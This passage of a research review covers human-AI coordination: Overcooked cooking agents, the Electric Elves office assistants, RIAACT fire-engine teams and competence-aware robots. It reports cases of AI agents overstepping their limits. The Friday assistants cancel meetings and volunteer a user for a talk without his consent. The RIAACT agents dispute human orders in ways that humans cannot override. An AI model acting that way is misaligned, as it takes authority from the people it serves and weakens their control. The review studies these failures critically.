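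A skilled partner can still cause trouble by following a different convention. Two copies of the cook that both walk counterclockwise earn 20 every time, but either one would earn 6 with the person who prefers to go clockwise. Neither copy can gain by changing direction alone, and Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that learning then stalls. In a competitive game, each side keeps exploiting the other's weaknesses and so keeps meeting new situations, but a cooperative pair that has found one good arrangement has no reason to look for others.

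In *PopGen* (2026), a cook trained by self-play failed with simulated partners that did only some of the jobs. One partner put onions in the pot but never started it or served soup. With this partner, the cook fetched a dish an average of 22 times per game but never started the pot and served no soup. With partners that only served, the cook put no onions in the pot. A cook trained with more varied partners switched to the missing jobs, but it served only 0.7 soups per game with the first partner.

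### Training with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues tried to fix this with data from people. They collected about 16 games between two humans in each of five kitchens and divided them into two sets. They used one set to train a human model by behavior cloning, which means learning to predict a person's next action from the current state. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error, to train a cook to work with this model. They tested the cook with a second human model, based on the other set of games.

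The self-play cooks did very well when paired with themselves, but with the test partner they struggled to match even a cook that imitated people. The cook trained with the human model did much better with that partner. In an experiment with a planning algorithm, planning helped when the planner had the exact model of its partner, but with the other human model the two cooks often got stuck in loops and earned little or nothing.

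Sixty people recruited online then played in all five kitchens, each with one of three cooks: one trained through self-play, one trained in a small population of agents that played with each other, and one trained with the human model. The cook trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = .01 against self-play and p < .01 against the population) but smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people learn to work around a rigid partner.

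These figures leave out 41 games, including ones in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. Carroll and colleagues suspected that these participants were testing where the agent would fail. With all the games included, the advantage over self-play is not quite significant (p = .06).

The rules give neither cook the right of way, so in practice the less flexible one gets it. In the kitchen with a central counter, the self-play cook usually tried to go around in one particular direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way. The cook trained with the human model kept to the shorter path when carrying a dish to the pot, but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

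A best response can also exploit errors in the human model. Hu and colleagues warn that the agent may learn odd moves that work on the model but confuse people, who may then quit. They propose choosing the action with the highest Q(a) + λ log π_BC(a), and tested this in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Q is the expected future reward, π_BC is the probability that the behavior-cloned model would take that action, and λ sets the weight given to human habits. Suppose λ is 0.1. One move is worth 10.2 but people make it 1% of the time, and another is worth 10.0 and people make it half the time. The adjusted values are about 9.7 and 9.9, so the agent makes the familiar move. The full method, which also searches ahead during play, did better than human experts when each played with a mixed group of unfamiliar people.

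### Unfamiliar people in unfamiliar kitchens

Human data is no longer essential for training these agents. Jha and colleagues went back to self-play but changed the kitchen constantly, using a generator that can produce about 10^17 layouts. People scored higher with the resulting agent than with agents from population-based training, and rated it the best partner of all the agents. Carroll and colleagues had guessed in 2019 that an agent that could play in any kitchen might have to learn more general ways of coordinating.

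Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) vary both the kitchen and the partner in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They first train several agents by self-play across many kitchens and keep early, half-trained and finished versions of each. A new agent then learns to work with all of them. It also learns to predict the next state of the kitchen, which it can do well only if it anticipates its partner's move.

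In the experiment, 73 people each played with six kinds of agent in one of two kitchens. The new agent had never trained in either kitchen, yet it had the highest average score. People also found it more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in the way than the others. In simulation, it adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, it put an onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, because the partner was likely to finish filling that pot. With a weaker partner, it walked to the other pot and added the last onion there, so that at least one soup would cook.

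Other recent work supports the same conclusion. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played one-minute games, and the paper's new method led to higher scores and fewer collisions per delivery. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) extends its human study to kitchens with three cooks. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), language models such as GPT-6 Astra write a cook's policy as a computer program.

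It is less clear how much of this progress is in coordination itself. *OvercookedV2* (2025) finds that agents do worse with strangers in the original game mostly because they reach states they never saw in training. An agent could therefore improve by practicing in more situations, without getting better at reading its partner. But conventions seem to matter too. Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. When both the partner and the goals' locations were new, self-play in varied environments performed only about half as well as their method.

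### When people could set the robot's priorities

All these studies train the robot to maximize the team's score. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, tested whether people want anything else from a partner. During training, their robot cook received a bonus or penalty for putting an onion in a pot, putting soup in a dish and delivering the soup. These values changed at random from game to game, in both size and sign, and the cook could see them. It therefore learned a single policy that a person can later steer by changing these values.

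The first experiment tested whether the cook was a good partner when all its settings were neutral and hidden. In each of the five kitchens, 59 people compared it twice with a self-play cook, playing with each for 45 seconds. Teams with the new cook delivered more soups in four kitchens, and most people preferred it in the same four. The exception was a divided kitchen where the robot's side handles all three adjustable jobs, so varying the settings did little to change how the cooks shared the work.

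In the second experiment, 116 people worked with three versions of this cook. With the controllable version, they set "delivering dishes" (which included putting soup in a dish) and "onions in pot" to encourage, neutral or discourage before each round, and couldn't change the settings during it. With the fixed version, they saw settings that they couldn't change, and with the hidden version they saw none. In each of two kitchens, each person played three rounds with each version, then chose one as a partner for a tenth round. Everyone earned a bonus for each dish delivered.

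After every round, people rated their partner on a 21-point scale. The table shows how much each factor changed the ratings with the other factors, including the score, held constant. The first two rows are comparisons with the hidden version.

| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings visible but fixed | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings chosen by the person | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
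| One more dish delivered | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

People cared about the score, but control over the cook raised its ratings for effectiveness and enjoyment slightly more than an extra dish did. Seeing the cook's settings was enough to make it more predictable, but only choosing them made it significantly more enjoyable, so people seem to have valued the authority itself and not just the information. They also penalized a cook more for ignoring its settings if they had chosen them. In a statistical model that accounted for earlier scores, the controllable cook was the most popular choice for the final round in every kitchen.

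Control didn't always improve the team's performance. In three kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although different settings scored as well or better. In a fourth, they were split between two settings that both scored below the best. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for a predictable partner, even if the team makes fewer dishes. People may instead have had too few rounds to find the best settings. The ratings are stronger evidence of this preference, because they compare partners at the same score.

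The result was similar for the card game Hanabi. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people played with AI partners, and the final score only weakly predicted which partners they liked. Better predictors included the variety of a partner's actions and how often it made obviously good or bad moves.

The controls are easy to add to the formal model. McDonald and Gonzalez treat the settings as a context that changes the robot's observations and rewards. But the cooks are then no longer equal, because only the person can set the other's priorities. The bonuses also go to only one cook, so the two no longer have exactly the same reward.

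### Guidance without orders

People can also feel more or less in charge when their formal rights stay the same. In *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2021) had 100 people chase targets through a maze, each with a computer partner. The person and the computer had to approach a target from opposite sides to catch it. The computer could work out which of two targets was the better choice, but people found this hard. Nakahashi and Yamada included a model of the person in the transition probabilities, which reduced the Dec-POMDP to a POMDP. They built three partners that differed only in what they assumed about the person.

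The supportive partner assumed that people stick to their own target, so it tried to identify that target and help. The explicit guide showed people the best target and assumed they would go for it. The implicit guide assumed that people infer a partner's target from its movements, so it chose paths that made its target obvious.

People caught the best target significantly more often with either guide than with the supportive partner, and the two guides did about equally well. Yet people felt they had more initiative with the implicit guide. In all three cases they controlled their own moves and nobody could overrule them, so neither the task reward nor formal rights explain this difference in perceived initiative. The maze was simple and had only two targets, which made the guide's intentions easy to read.

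### What a refusal means

Seo, Han and Unhelkar (2023), in *Automated Task-Time Interventions to Improve Teamwork using Imitation Learning*, explicitly assume that teammates are equals. They model a team as a Dec-POMDP and describe this as "particularly relevant for teams with no hierarchy". Their coaching program monitors the team and recommends each member's next action if the expected gain outweighs the disruption of interrupting. Each member accepts the advice with a fixed probability, which was 1 in their simulations.

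*Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested such a coach with real people, with the probability set to 0.9. Sixty people each worked with a robot, 30 of them with the coach. In a box-moving task, the coached teams scored 90.8 on average and the others 78.6. In a simulated flood with seven victims, the coached teams rescued 6.1 on average and the others 5.3. People could ignore the advice, but the coach paused the task until they clicked a button to confirm they had seen it.

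These models leave out ways that people can refuse or redirect a machine. Some of Carroll and colleagues' participants blocked the robot on purpose, and the main analysis excluded their games. Overcooked has no action for telling the other cook to stop or to make something else.

Defenders of the approach can reply that refusing is another kind of behavior. If people ignore one recommendation in ten, the human model can include that, and if they need a stop button, the designer can add one to the human's set of actions. The results with the coach suggest that even a crude model of refusal can help a team.

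This reply works if the machine only has to predict what the person will do, but it is weaker if the person has a good reason to refuse. Suppose the coach assigns an 80% probability to its advice being right. If people refuse 10% of the time whether or not the advice is good, a refusal is no evidence about the advice, and the probability should stay at 80%. But if they refuse good advice 5% of the time and bad advice 60% of the time, a refusal should lower the probability to 25%. The coach in these studies can detect from a person's movements that they have gone elsewhere, but it evaluates its advice by a fixed reward, so it may repeat the same advice.

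Nakahashi and Yamada's explicit guide is even less responsive. It initially assigns a probability of 1 to the person heading for the best target, and Bayes' rule can't lower that probability. If the person walks toward the other target, the guide keeps planning as if the person had agreed. To learn from a refusal, a machine must allow that the person may have information about the goal that it lacks. Assistance games start from this idea.

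## Office agents that decide when to ask their users

Office software often needs to hand a decision to its user, who has information that the software lacks, such as whether they are about to leave for a meeting. But people can be slow to answer, and a program that waits for its user may keep everyone else waiting too. Researchers at the University of Southern California ran into this problem with Electric Elves, a team of software assistants that their group used heavily from June to December 2000.

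Each person had an agent named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes how Friday tracked its user through their calendar, their computer activity and a GPS receiver on a handheld computer. If the user seemed unlikely to reach a meeting in time, Friday asked them whether to delay it, cancel it or let it go ahead without them, and passed the answer to the other people's agents. If no answer came, Friday had to decide alone. USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* recounts how team leader Milind Tambe got stuck in traffic while fetching a visitor from the airport, and his agent acted without his input. Friday also ordered lunch and bid for its user in auctions that chose a presenter for each research meeting.

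*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011), a journal article from 2002 that went online in 2011, defines the problem with six elements: an agent (Friday), a joint activity (the meeting), the agent's role in it (getting its user there on time), a constraint that ties the roles together (everyone must be there at once), a decision to make (whether the user will attend at the scheduled time) and a set of entities that can make it (the user and Friday). Authority here means control over this decision, which Friday can give to the user and take back. The other people at the meeting have no say in the decision, although any delay affects them.

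### A learned rule that failed

The first version of Friday learned from its user's past answers. It used C4.5, a standard method for building decision trees, to learn one tree for choosing an action and another for deciding whether to ask the user first. When the second tree's output was to ask, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer, leaving colleagues in the meeting room unsure whether to start. The researchers then added a time limit, so that if the user didn't answer within five minutes, Friday followed the first tree.

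This worked better, but problems appeared when they ran the system around the clock. Tambe's Friday canceled a meeting with the division director and once volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. Pynadath's Friday ran out of time and canceled the group's weekly research meeting. In another case, a Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

In both of the mistakes that affected Tambe, Friday had drawn too general a rule from a few examples. More data might have helped, and Scerri and colleagues accept that with a very large amount, the trees could in theory have learned all the special cases. The time limit was a separate problem. It returned the decision to an agent that had asked for help because it couldn't decide well, whether a mistake would be trivial or embarrassing. The rule for delays was also based only on the present moment, so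 Friday never compared ten short delays with one long one.

### The price of waiting for an answer

Scerri and colleagues replaced the rule with a planned sequence of actions, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. Some of the actions hand the decision to somebody, possibly with a time limit. The others, written D, change the team's arrangements to allow more time, for example by delaying the meeting. The sequence stops as soon as whoever is in control makes the decision. If H is the human and A the agent, H(5)A means "ask the user, wait up to five minutes, then decide alone", which is what the agent did under the failed rule every time it asked. HDA means "ask, delay the meeting if there is no answer, and eventually decide alone".

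The expected utility of a strategy is an average over the times at which the decision might come:

EU = ∫ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt, for t from 0 to ∞

- P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t. It depends on who is in control at that moment.
- EQ(t) is the expected quality of that decision. It weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability, so an agent that might make a costly mistake has a low EQ.
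- W(t) is the cost to the team of having waited until t. It never falls, and it stops rising at a deadline after which further delay does no more harm.

If Friday asks the user and takes the decision back at time T, the integral splits in two:

EU(HA) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [EQ_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [∫_T^∞ P(t) dt] × [EQ_A(T) − W(T)]

The first term covers answers that arrive in time. The second is the probability that no answer does, multiplied by the value of Friday's own decision minus the loss from waiting.

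A delay has a length, D_value, and a penalty, D_cost, for the trouble it causes. If Friday announces the delay at time Δ, the total penalty at a later time t is W(Δ) + [W(t − D_value) − W(Δ − D_value)] + D_cost. W(Δ) is the penalty for waiting until the announcement. After that, the waiting penalty grows as if it were D_value minutes earlier.

Suppose a meeting has just begun without the user. The user's decision would be worth 20 and Friday's 10. In each five-minute period, the user answers with probability one half. The team loses 2 in the first period of waiting, and the loss doubles each period until an hour has passed, after which the team loses nothing more. For simplicity, any answer arrives at the end of a period.

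If Friday asks and waits up to ten minutes, the user answers in the first period half the time, which yields 20 − 2 = 18. A quarter of the time they answer in the second, which yields 20 − 6 = 14. Otherwise Friday decides, for 10 − 6 = 4. The average is 9 + 3.5 + 1 = 13.5. The same method gives the values of other strategies:

| Strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Decide alone at once | 10 |
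| Ask, wait 5 minutes, decide alone | 13 |
| Ask, wait 10 minutes, decide alone | 13.5 |
| Ask, wait 15 minutes, decide alone | 12.75 |
| Ask and wait for as long as it takes | −4 |
| Ask, wait 5 minutes, delay the meeting by 5 minutes at a cost of 1, wait 10 more, decide alone | 14.25 |

Each further period of waiting gives Friday an even chance of getting a decision worth 10 more than its own. The expected gain of 5 exceeds the utility lost by waiting in the first two periods, but not in the third. Delaying the meeting helps because it reduces the loss from further waiting, but if the delay itself lost 3 instead of 1, it would lower the expected utility to 13.25. If the user is away from their desk and answers only one time in ten, a period of waiting has an expected gain of 1 and loses at least 2, so Friday shouldn't hold up the meeting to ask.

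Scerri and colleagues prove that whether an agent should eventually take the decision back depends on how the penalty for waiting grows. If the penalty in the example were 4 in every period, waiting another period would always be worthwhile, however long the user had been silent. They also prove that no fixed number of delays is right for every problem. With the functions they examine, a delay is most valuable when the chance of an answer is moderate, because a user who is almost certain to answer doesn't need the extra time and one who almost never answers won't use it.

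They generated random problems with 3 to 25 possible decision makers to see how often complex strategies work best. In 70% of the problems, the best strategy transferred control more than once. But the penalty for waiting grew exponentially in all of them, which favors taking control back. When the penalty grew very slowly, the best strategy was usually to give the decision to the most capable decision maker and leave it there.

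### From a strategy to an MDP

A fixed sequence can't respond if the user walks back into the building halfway through. Scerri and colleagues therefore modeled the choice of strategy as an MDP, whose policy gives an action for every state. In the basic version, the state records who has control, any answer so far and the time. Friday can transfer control, wait or use a D action. Transferring control or waiting moves the clock forward one step, and the user answers during that step with the probability given by P(t). A D action takes no time but moves the clock back by D_value. The rewards are the terms of the formula, so the best policy for this MDP is also the best strategy. Each step subtracts its share of the waiting cost, each D action subtracts D_cost, and an answer adds its expected quality and ends the process.

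The version for meetings adds the user's location and the status of the meeting, for a total of 2,800 states per meeting. It also includes a cost for interrupting the user, which is higher for a phone message than for a dialog box on their screen. A fourth delay of the same meeting has an infinite cost, so Friday can't repeat the 50 short delays. In one policy that Chalupsky and colleagues describe, Friday asks the user what to do if they haven't arrived five minutes before the start. It waits when the meeting is due to begin, and if the user still isn't there five minutes later, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes on its own authority.

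As in the kitchen, a model of the person becomes part of the robot's environment and leaves an ordinary MDP to solve, but this model contains far less. Friday needs to know how quickly its user tends to answer and how good the answers are, and it assumes that any answer is correct. It also plans as if the other agents weren't making similar choices. If one Friday is about to delay a meeting, another could spare its own user the question, but the MDP can't represent this. The MDP also doesn't account for the fact that a user with ten questions on the screen will answer each one more slowly. Scerri and colleagues left both problems for later work.

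Some users wanted a guarantee that Friday would ask them in particular situations, so the researchers let them add constraints. Several people forbade their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others required Friday to ask whenever they were in their office at the time of a meeting, because they knew they would answer. The planning algorithm first avoids anything that a user has forbidden, then meets as many of their requirements as it can, and only then maximizes expected reward. Friday therefore won't take a forbidden action however high the expected reward, whereas it might if a violation simply carried a large finite penalty. The constraints thus gave users authority over when Friday could decide for itself. Combining all ten of the users' constraints removed 1,180 of 2,760 states and cut the time needed to compute a policy by 28%.

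### Seven months in the office

Ten people used the system heavily, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings over the seven months. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or canceled, and Friday usually made at least half of the delays on its own. The agents settled five of the seven auctions for a presenter without human help. People stepped in for the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

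After the MDP replaced the decision trees, none of the four embarrassing mistakes happened again. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a user a few minutes earlier than necessary. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a before-and-after comparison in a single office, and the users included Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe. People who build an assistant may be more patient with it than other users and better at anticipating what it will do.

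The formula predicted the agents' behavior fairly well. Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took an average of five minutes to answer at their desks, an hour on a handheld computer and two days when asked whether to give a presentation. For a small meeting with the user at their desk, asking first and then deciding alone had an expected utility of 41.9, compared with 14.8 for deciding alone at once and −277 for waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first had no higher expected utility than deciding alone. The MDP's policies mostly matched the best simple strategy, except that they often began with a delay or two to reduce uncertainty about where the user was.

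For the auctions, the analysis showed that the MDP was unnecessary. The meetings were much alike and bids arrived in a similar pattern each time, so one strategy was enough: let the human team leader choose, and close the auction automatically if the leader doesn't. Three lines of code replaced the MDP, and in a test on logs from past auctions, they closed the bidding at about the same times as the MDP had.

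In one experiment, as the researchers raised the penalty for rearranging a meeting, Friday at first asked its user more often, and then less. When the penalty is small, Friday can delay the meeting without asking, and when it is very large, Friday can safely rule out a delay. The user's input is most useful in between, when the choice is close. Raising the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting had a similar effect, for a different reason. When that penalty was high, Friday decided for itself, even though its decisions were poor, because it couldn't risk a slow answer.

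People changed their behavior as well. Some came to meetings a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and delayed everyone. Others disliked having their location posted on a web page. The group had set out to study coordination among software agents and hadn't expected such problems. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective on what went wrong, draws lessons about privacy, autonomy and social norms. Because of the retrospective, the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, later listed the project as *Electric Elves* (2008), under "Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms".

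### When the human's order looks wrong

Friday could assume that its user's answers were correct because they mostly concerned the user's own plans. By contrast, a fire chief who directs six engines from a control room sees the whole city but may not know that one engine's street is blocked. In earlier disaster simulations, human advice sometimes made a team of agents perform worse, and the agents did badly if they accepted all of it or rejected all of it.

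In *RIAACT* (2008), Schurr, Marecki and Tambe argued that the existing methods couldn't deal with this. A strategy like Friday's ends once somebody makes a decision, so the agents can't question it. The methods also divide time into steps. Long steps may cause a team to miss the moment when it should act, while short ones greatly increase the number of states. With a deadline 20 seconds away and steps of a tenth of a second, the planner needs 200 copies of every state.

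RIAACT stands for "Resolving Inconsistencies with Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time". It uses a time-dependent MDP with the tuple ⟨S, A, P, D, R⟩. Here D gives a probability distribution for how long each action takes, and does not refer to delaying a meeting. The reward R(s, a, s′, t) depends on the time t at which the action finishes, and the policy π(s, t) gives an action for every state at every instant. For each state, the planner stores one function that gives the state's value for any amount of time left, instead of copying the state for each time step.

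A decision can be in one of seven states. In the first two, either the agents or the human controls it. Once one side has decided, the other either disputes the decision or doesn't, which makes four more states. In the last, the team has carried out the decision. The four possible actions are to transfer control, decide, resolve a dispute and carry out the decision. The agents dispute a human order if they believe it will substantially reduce the team's average reward.

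Trying to resolve a dispute over an order risks missing the deadline. Suppose the team would save five buildings on average by carrying out the disputed order and eight by resolving the dispute first, but none if it misses the deadline. Resolving the dispute is then worthwhile only if the team has at least a 62.5% chance of finishing in time. If resolution takes nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five, the team needs about 10.6 seconds, plus the time it takes to carry out the order. If it has less time, it should carry out the order as it stands.

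Schurr and colleagues computed such thresholds for a team of six agents, using the same distribution for the time to resolve a dispute. A human who has control should keep it until 3.6 seconds before the deadline and then transfer it to the agents, whose decisions are worse on average but much faster. When the human disputes the agents' decision, the team should try to resolve the dispute only if at least 14.8 seconds remain.

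Solving a Dec-POMDP would take far too long in an emergency, so one agent instead computes the policy and sends it to the others as a team plan. When any agent detects a problem with an order, they all commit to resolving it together, so the human doesn't get the same objection from six fire engines.

### Testing the policy on simulated fires

The main experiment used DEFACTO, a disaster simulator in which six fire engines fought several fires that threatened up to ten buildings. A simulated human had just given an order that the agents disputed, and 8.7 seconds remained before the fires spread out of control. The researchers assumed that the agents' objection was useful half the time. They compared RIAACT with teams that always accepted the order and teams that always rejected it, and averaged the results over 50 runs.

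RIAACT saved more buildings than either fixed rule, but its advantage shrank as disputes took longer to resolve, which makes sense given the 8.7-second deadline. A team will almost certainly meet the deadline if a resolution takes three seconds on average, with a standard deviation of one, but has only about a 5% chance if it takes twelve, with a standard deviation of two. RIAACT's advantage was smallest in the twelve-second case but still statistically significant (p = .016).

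These results show that a team can gain from questioning orders when it has time, if the model's numbers are right. They don't show that a real fire chief could settle an argument with software in three seconds, because the researchers chose the durations. The researchers also did not specify how the two sides reach agreement, since they designed RIAACT to work with any method of resolving disputes.

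The rules about authority have a gap, because the policy determines whether the team executes a disputed order or holds it up for discussion, and the human has no action for overriding an objection. Whether the agents dispute an order also depends on their estimate of the reward, which in the experiments was the number of buildings saved. Suppose the chief sends engines away from the largest fire because people are trapped in a smaller one. The agents would expect this order to save fewer buildings, so they would dispute it and use up seconds that the trapped people need. Objections are useful when the agents know more than the human about the streets and the fires, but here the human knows more about the team's goal.

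## Robots that depend on a human operator

A delivery robot at a busy road can operate at four levels of autonomy: a person can drive it across by remote control, approve the crossing in advance, watch and step in if necessary, or leave it alone. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) presents a planner that chooses among these levels and learns from the person's reactions which one suits each situation. The person always has the final say, so the robot has to predict what they will decide.

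### Turning approvals and overrides into probabilities

Each level has its own rule for what happens when the robot attempts an action. In the table, P_R is the chance of reaching state s′ if the robot acts, and P_H is the chance if the human acts. The term [s′ = s] is 1 if the robot stays where it is and 0 otherwise.

| Level of autonomy | What the human does | Chance of reaching state s′ |
|---|---|---|
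| None | Drives the robot | P_H |
| Verified | Approves or rejects the action beforehand | p(approve) × P_R + p(reject) × [s′ = s] |
| Supervised | Watches and can take over | p(no reaction) × P_R + p(override) × P_H |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | P_R |

The robot estimates the probability of each reaction from experience. If the person has approved 18 of 20 similar crossings, for instance, p(approve) is about 0.9. It also has to estimate P_H, because it doesn't know where a person who takes over will drive it.

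The robot should finish the task at the lowest expected cost, including the cost of the person's time. In a hypothetical example, each step costs 1, asking for approval adds 2, supervision adds 1 and having the person drive adds 10. The robot always gets across if nobody stops it. In light traffic, the person approves 90% of requests and overrides 10% of supervised crossings. Asking first costs 3 per attempt and takes 1/0.9 attempts on average, so the expected cost is about 3.3. Crossing under supervision costs 2, plus a 10% chance of another 10 if the person has to drive, so the expected cost is 3. In heavy traffic, the person approves half of the requests and overrides half of the supervised crossings, which raises the expected costs to 6 for asking first and 7 for crossing under supervision. The robot should therefore cross under supervision in light traffic and ask first in heavy traffic.

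The robot plans its route and its levels of autonomy together. A state combines the task state with the level the robot has just used, and an action combines a task action with the level at which to attempt it. The previous level matters because switching levels can carry a penalty, such as the time needed to call somebody to a screen. With four levels, there are four times as many states and actions, but the problem is still an ordinary MDP. The robot can also look ahead, for example by taking a longer route to avoid a road where it would need a driver.

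An autonomy profile lists the levels of autonomy a robot may use for each action in each state. Some limits are legal or technical, while others are temporary precautions. If the profile is too strict, the robot may never reach the best level, and if it is too loose, the robot may do something dangerous while it is still learning. Basich and colleagues suggest strict limits where failure would have serious consequences. They also propose gated exploration, in which the robot must get a person's permission before it tries a level outside the profile. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* similarly argues that today's software agents should respect the limits a user has chosen even as they gain autonomy.

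*Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) defines a robot's competence as the best level of autonomy for a situation, given the human help available. The robot can learn its limits without knowing the reasons for them. For example, even if its sensors can't detect black ice, it can learn that people stop it on certain sidewalks. However, under this definition, competence depends partly on the person supervising. If a nervous supervisor stops the robot at every second crossing, it should ask before crossing, however well it drives.

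### When the operator is tired or unskilled

The original model also assumes that its single operator never changes, reacting consistently and always performing safely. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) compares such an operator to a "stationary black box oracle". It lists this assumption among the weaknesses of the model, which Basich and Zilberstein had helped to develop. A robot that plans on this assumption may hand control to an exhausted person when it would do better alone.

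In *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, Costen, Rigter and colleagues propose treating the operator's condition as a hidden part of the state. This makes the problem a mixed-observability MDP, a POMDP in which the agent sees only some parts of the state. In their main example, a drone must take a good photo at each of four places. A photo succeeds 90% of the time if an alert operator takes it, 30% if a tired one does and 60% if the drone acts alone. The operator starts out alert and may become tired after any photo.

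The drone can't see whether the operator is tired and can learn this only from the photos the operator takes. If it believes that the operator is alert with probability 0.8, it expects the operator's next photo to have a 78% chance of succeeding, so it should hand over control. If that photo fails, Bayes' rule lowers the belief to about 0.36 and the chance of success to 52%, so the drone should take the next photo itself.

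In simulations, the drone used less fuel with this method than with two planners that didn't learn from the photos. The difference was largest when the operator tired sooner than those planners were designed for. A planner designed for an operator who stays alert for seven photos kept handing control to a tired operator, while the new method soon stopped doing so. Costen and colleagues also tested the method on Angry Birds, a video game in which the player shoots birds at pigs with a catapult. One of two programs, a former competition winner or a much weaker player, took the human's place. The method hit more pigs than a planner that used the average of the two, except when the player's skill was almost certain in advance. Neither test involved real people, who may vary in ways that two fixed conditions don't capture.

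Mahmud and colleagues instead assume that the robot can observe the operator's condition, for example because the control room's software records who is busy. They add this condition to the state of the competence-aware model and specify how it changes. The change can depend on the robot's action and level of autonomy, since a robot that enters a dangerous area may trigger an alarm that gets an operator's attention.

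They use a small example to show what this adds. A robot can reach a destination worth 100 by crossing ice, or one worth 10 by a safe route. Expert operators can drive on ice, but apprentices and the robot usually slide into the water. The original competence-aware robot can't tell the operators apart, so it estimates that an operator crosses the ice about half the time, and it always takes the safe route. Costen and colleagues' method switches between complete policies computed in advance. The robot's own policy heads for the destination worth 10, so the expert has to drive from the start. The new planner lets the robot drive to the ice and hands over control only there.

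In a simulated drone task like the earlier one, an operator who served several drones could be available, partly available or busy. Mahmud and colleagues gave all the planners accurate information about the operator:

| Planner | Task reward | Cost of human time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator does everything | 262.5 | 240.8 | 21.7 |
| Original competence-aware model | 260.0 | 143.7 | 116.0 |
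| Switching between fixed policies | 285.8 | 178.4 | 107.4 |
| Switching, with human time counted | 227.8 | 52.4 | 174.9 |
| New model | 212.6 | 24.4 | 188.2 |

The new model has the highest total but the lowest task reward of the five. It gets that total by using far less of the operator's time, so the result depends on the penalty for using that time. If the penalty were less than about 48% of the assumed value, the policy that ignores it would have scored higher than the new model's policy, although the new planner would then have chosen a different policy.

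When the robots had to learn how the operator reacts, the new model eventually chose the best level of autonomy every time, while the original model did so only 78% of the time. More data can't fix this, because the original model averages over conditions that require different levels. In a second simulation, a delivery vehicle had two remote operators, one of whom had an unreliable connection. The new model had the lowest average cost on all eight routes, beating the original model by about 1% to 19% depending on the route.

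### Robots that bid for help

When several robots depend on one operator, they must share that person's attention. Costen, Gautier and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*, study a team in which the operator can help at most one robot at a time. The operator's skill is unknown but constant, and the robots share a belief about it. As in the sensor network, planning for the whole team together soon takes too long as robots are added.

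In this method, each robot plans separately and bids for the operator's help. Its bid is the expected reward if the operator performs the robot's next action minus the expected reward if the robot acts alone. The highest positive bid wins, and everyone updates the shared belief after seeing how well the operator performs.

When robots bid separately, they undervalue information that other robots could use. For example, suppose an operator is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and succeeds at any task 90% of the time if skilled and 10% if not. Robot 1 has a task worth 10 and would succeed 60% of the time alone. The operator would succeed 50% of the time on average, so robot 1 bids 5 − 6 = −1 and acts alone. Robot 2 then has a task worth 100, at which it succeeds half the time with or without the operator. The team earns 6 + 50 = 56 on average.

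If the operator attempts robot 1's task anyway, the team earns 1 less on that task. But if the operator succeeds, the probability that they are skilled rises to 90%, and their chance of success at robot 2's task rises to 82%. If they fail, robot 2 acts alone and has a 50% chance of success. On average, the team then earns 66 from robot 2's task and 71 in total.

To encourage such tests, Costen and colleagues add a bonus to the reward used for planning:

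adjusted reward = (1 − α) × reward + α × expected fall in the variance of the belief about the operator

The number α sets the weight given to learning. This correction is crude because it also rewards learning that no robot can use. In a simulation with two robots and ten tasks each, bidding did about as well as joint planning when α was between 0.4 and 0.6, but worse at extreme values. Bidding took two minutes per decision, while joint planning took 10.5 minutes. With a third robot, joint planning took about 193 minutes.

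In another simulation, four robots crossed a city and sometimes got stuck until the operator helped. The average reward was −132 with bidding and −200 with an earlier method that assumes the operator's success rates are known in advance. Bidding also did better with every team size from two to eight robots, though the reward per robot fell as more robots shared the operator. An operator whose performance changes during the task, as in the earlier drone example, is left for future work.

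The operator can't choose which robot to help, because the controller sends them to the robot with the winning bid. People find it hard to pick the right robot from a large group, but the operator may know something that isn't in any of the bids, such as which robot is carrying medicine.

### Commands that each robot interprets for itself

An operator who supervises a team can also tell the robots what to achieve and let them decide how to move. In *Multi-Agent Planning with High-Level Human Guidance*, Wu, Zilberstein and Jennings add a set of commands, C, to the Dec-POMDP. The reward R(s, c, a) depends on the current command c, but the transition probabilities don't. The human therefore has authority over the team's goal but no direct control over the robots' movements.

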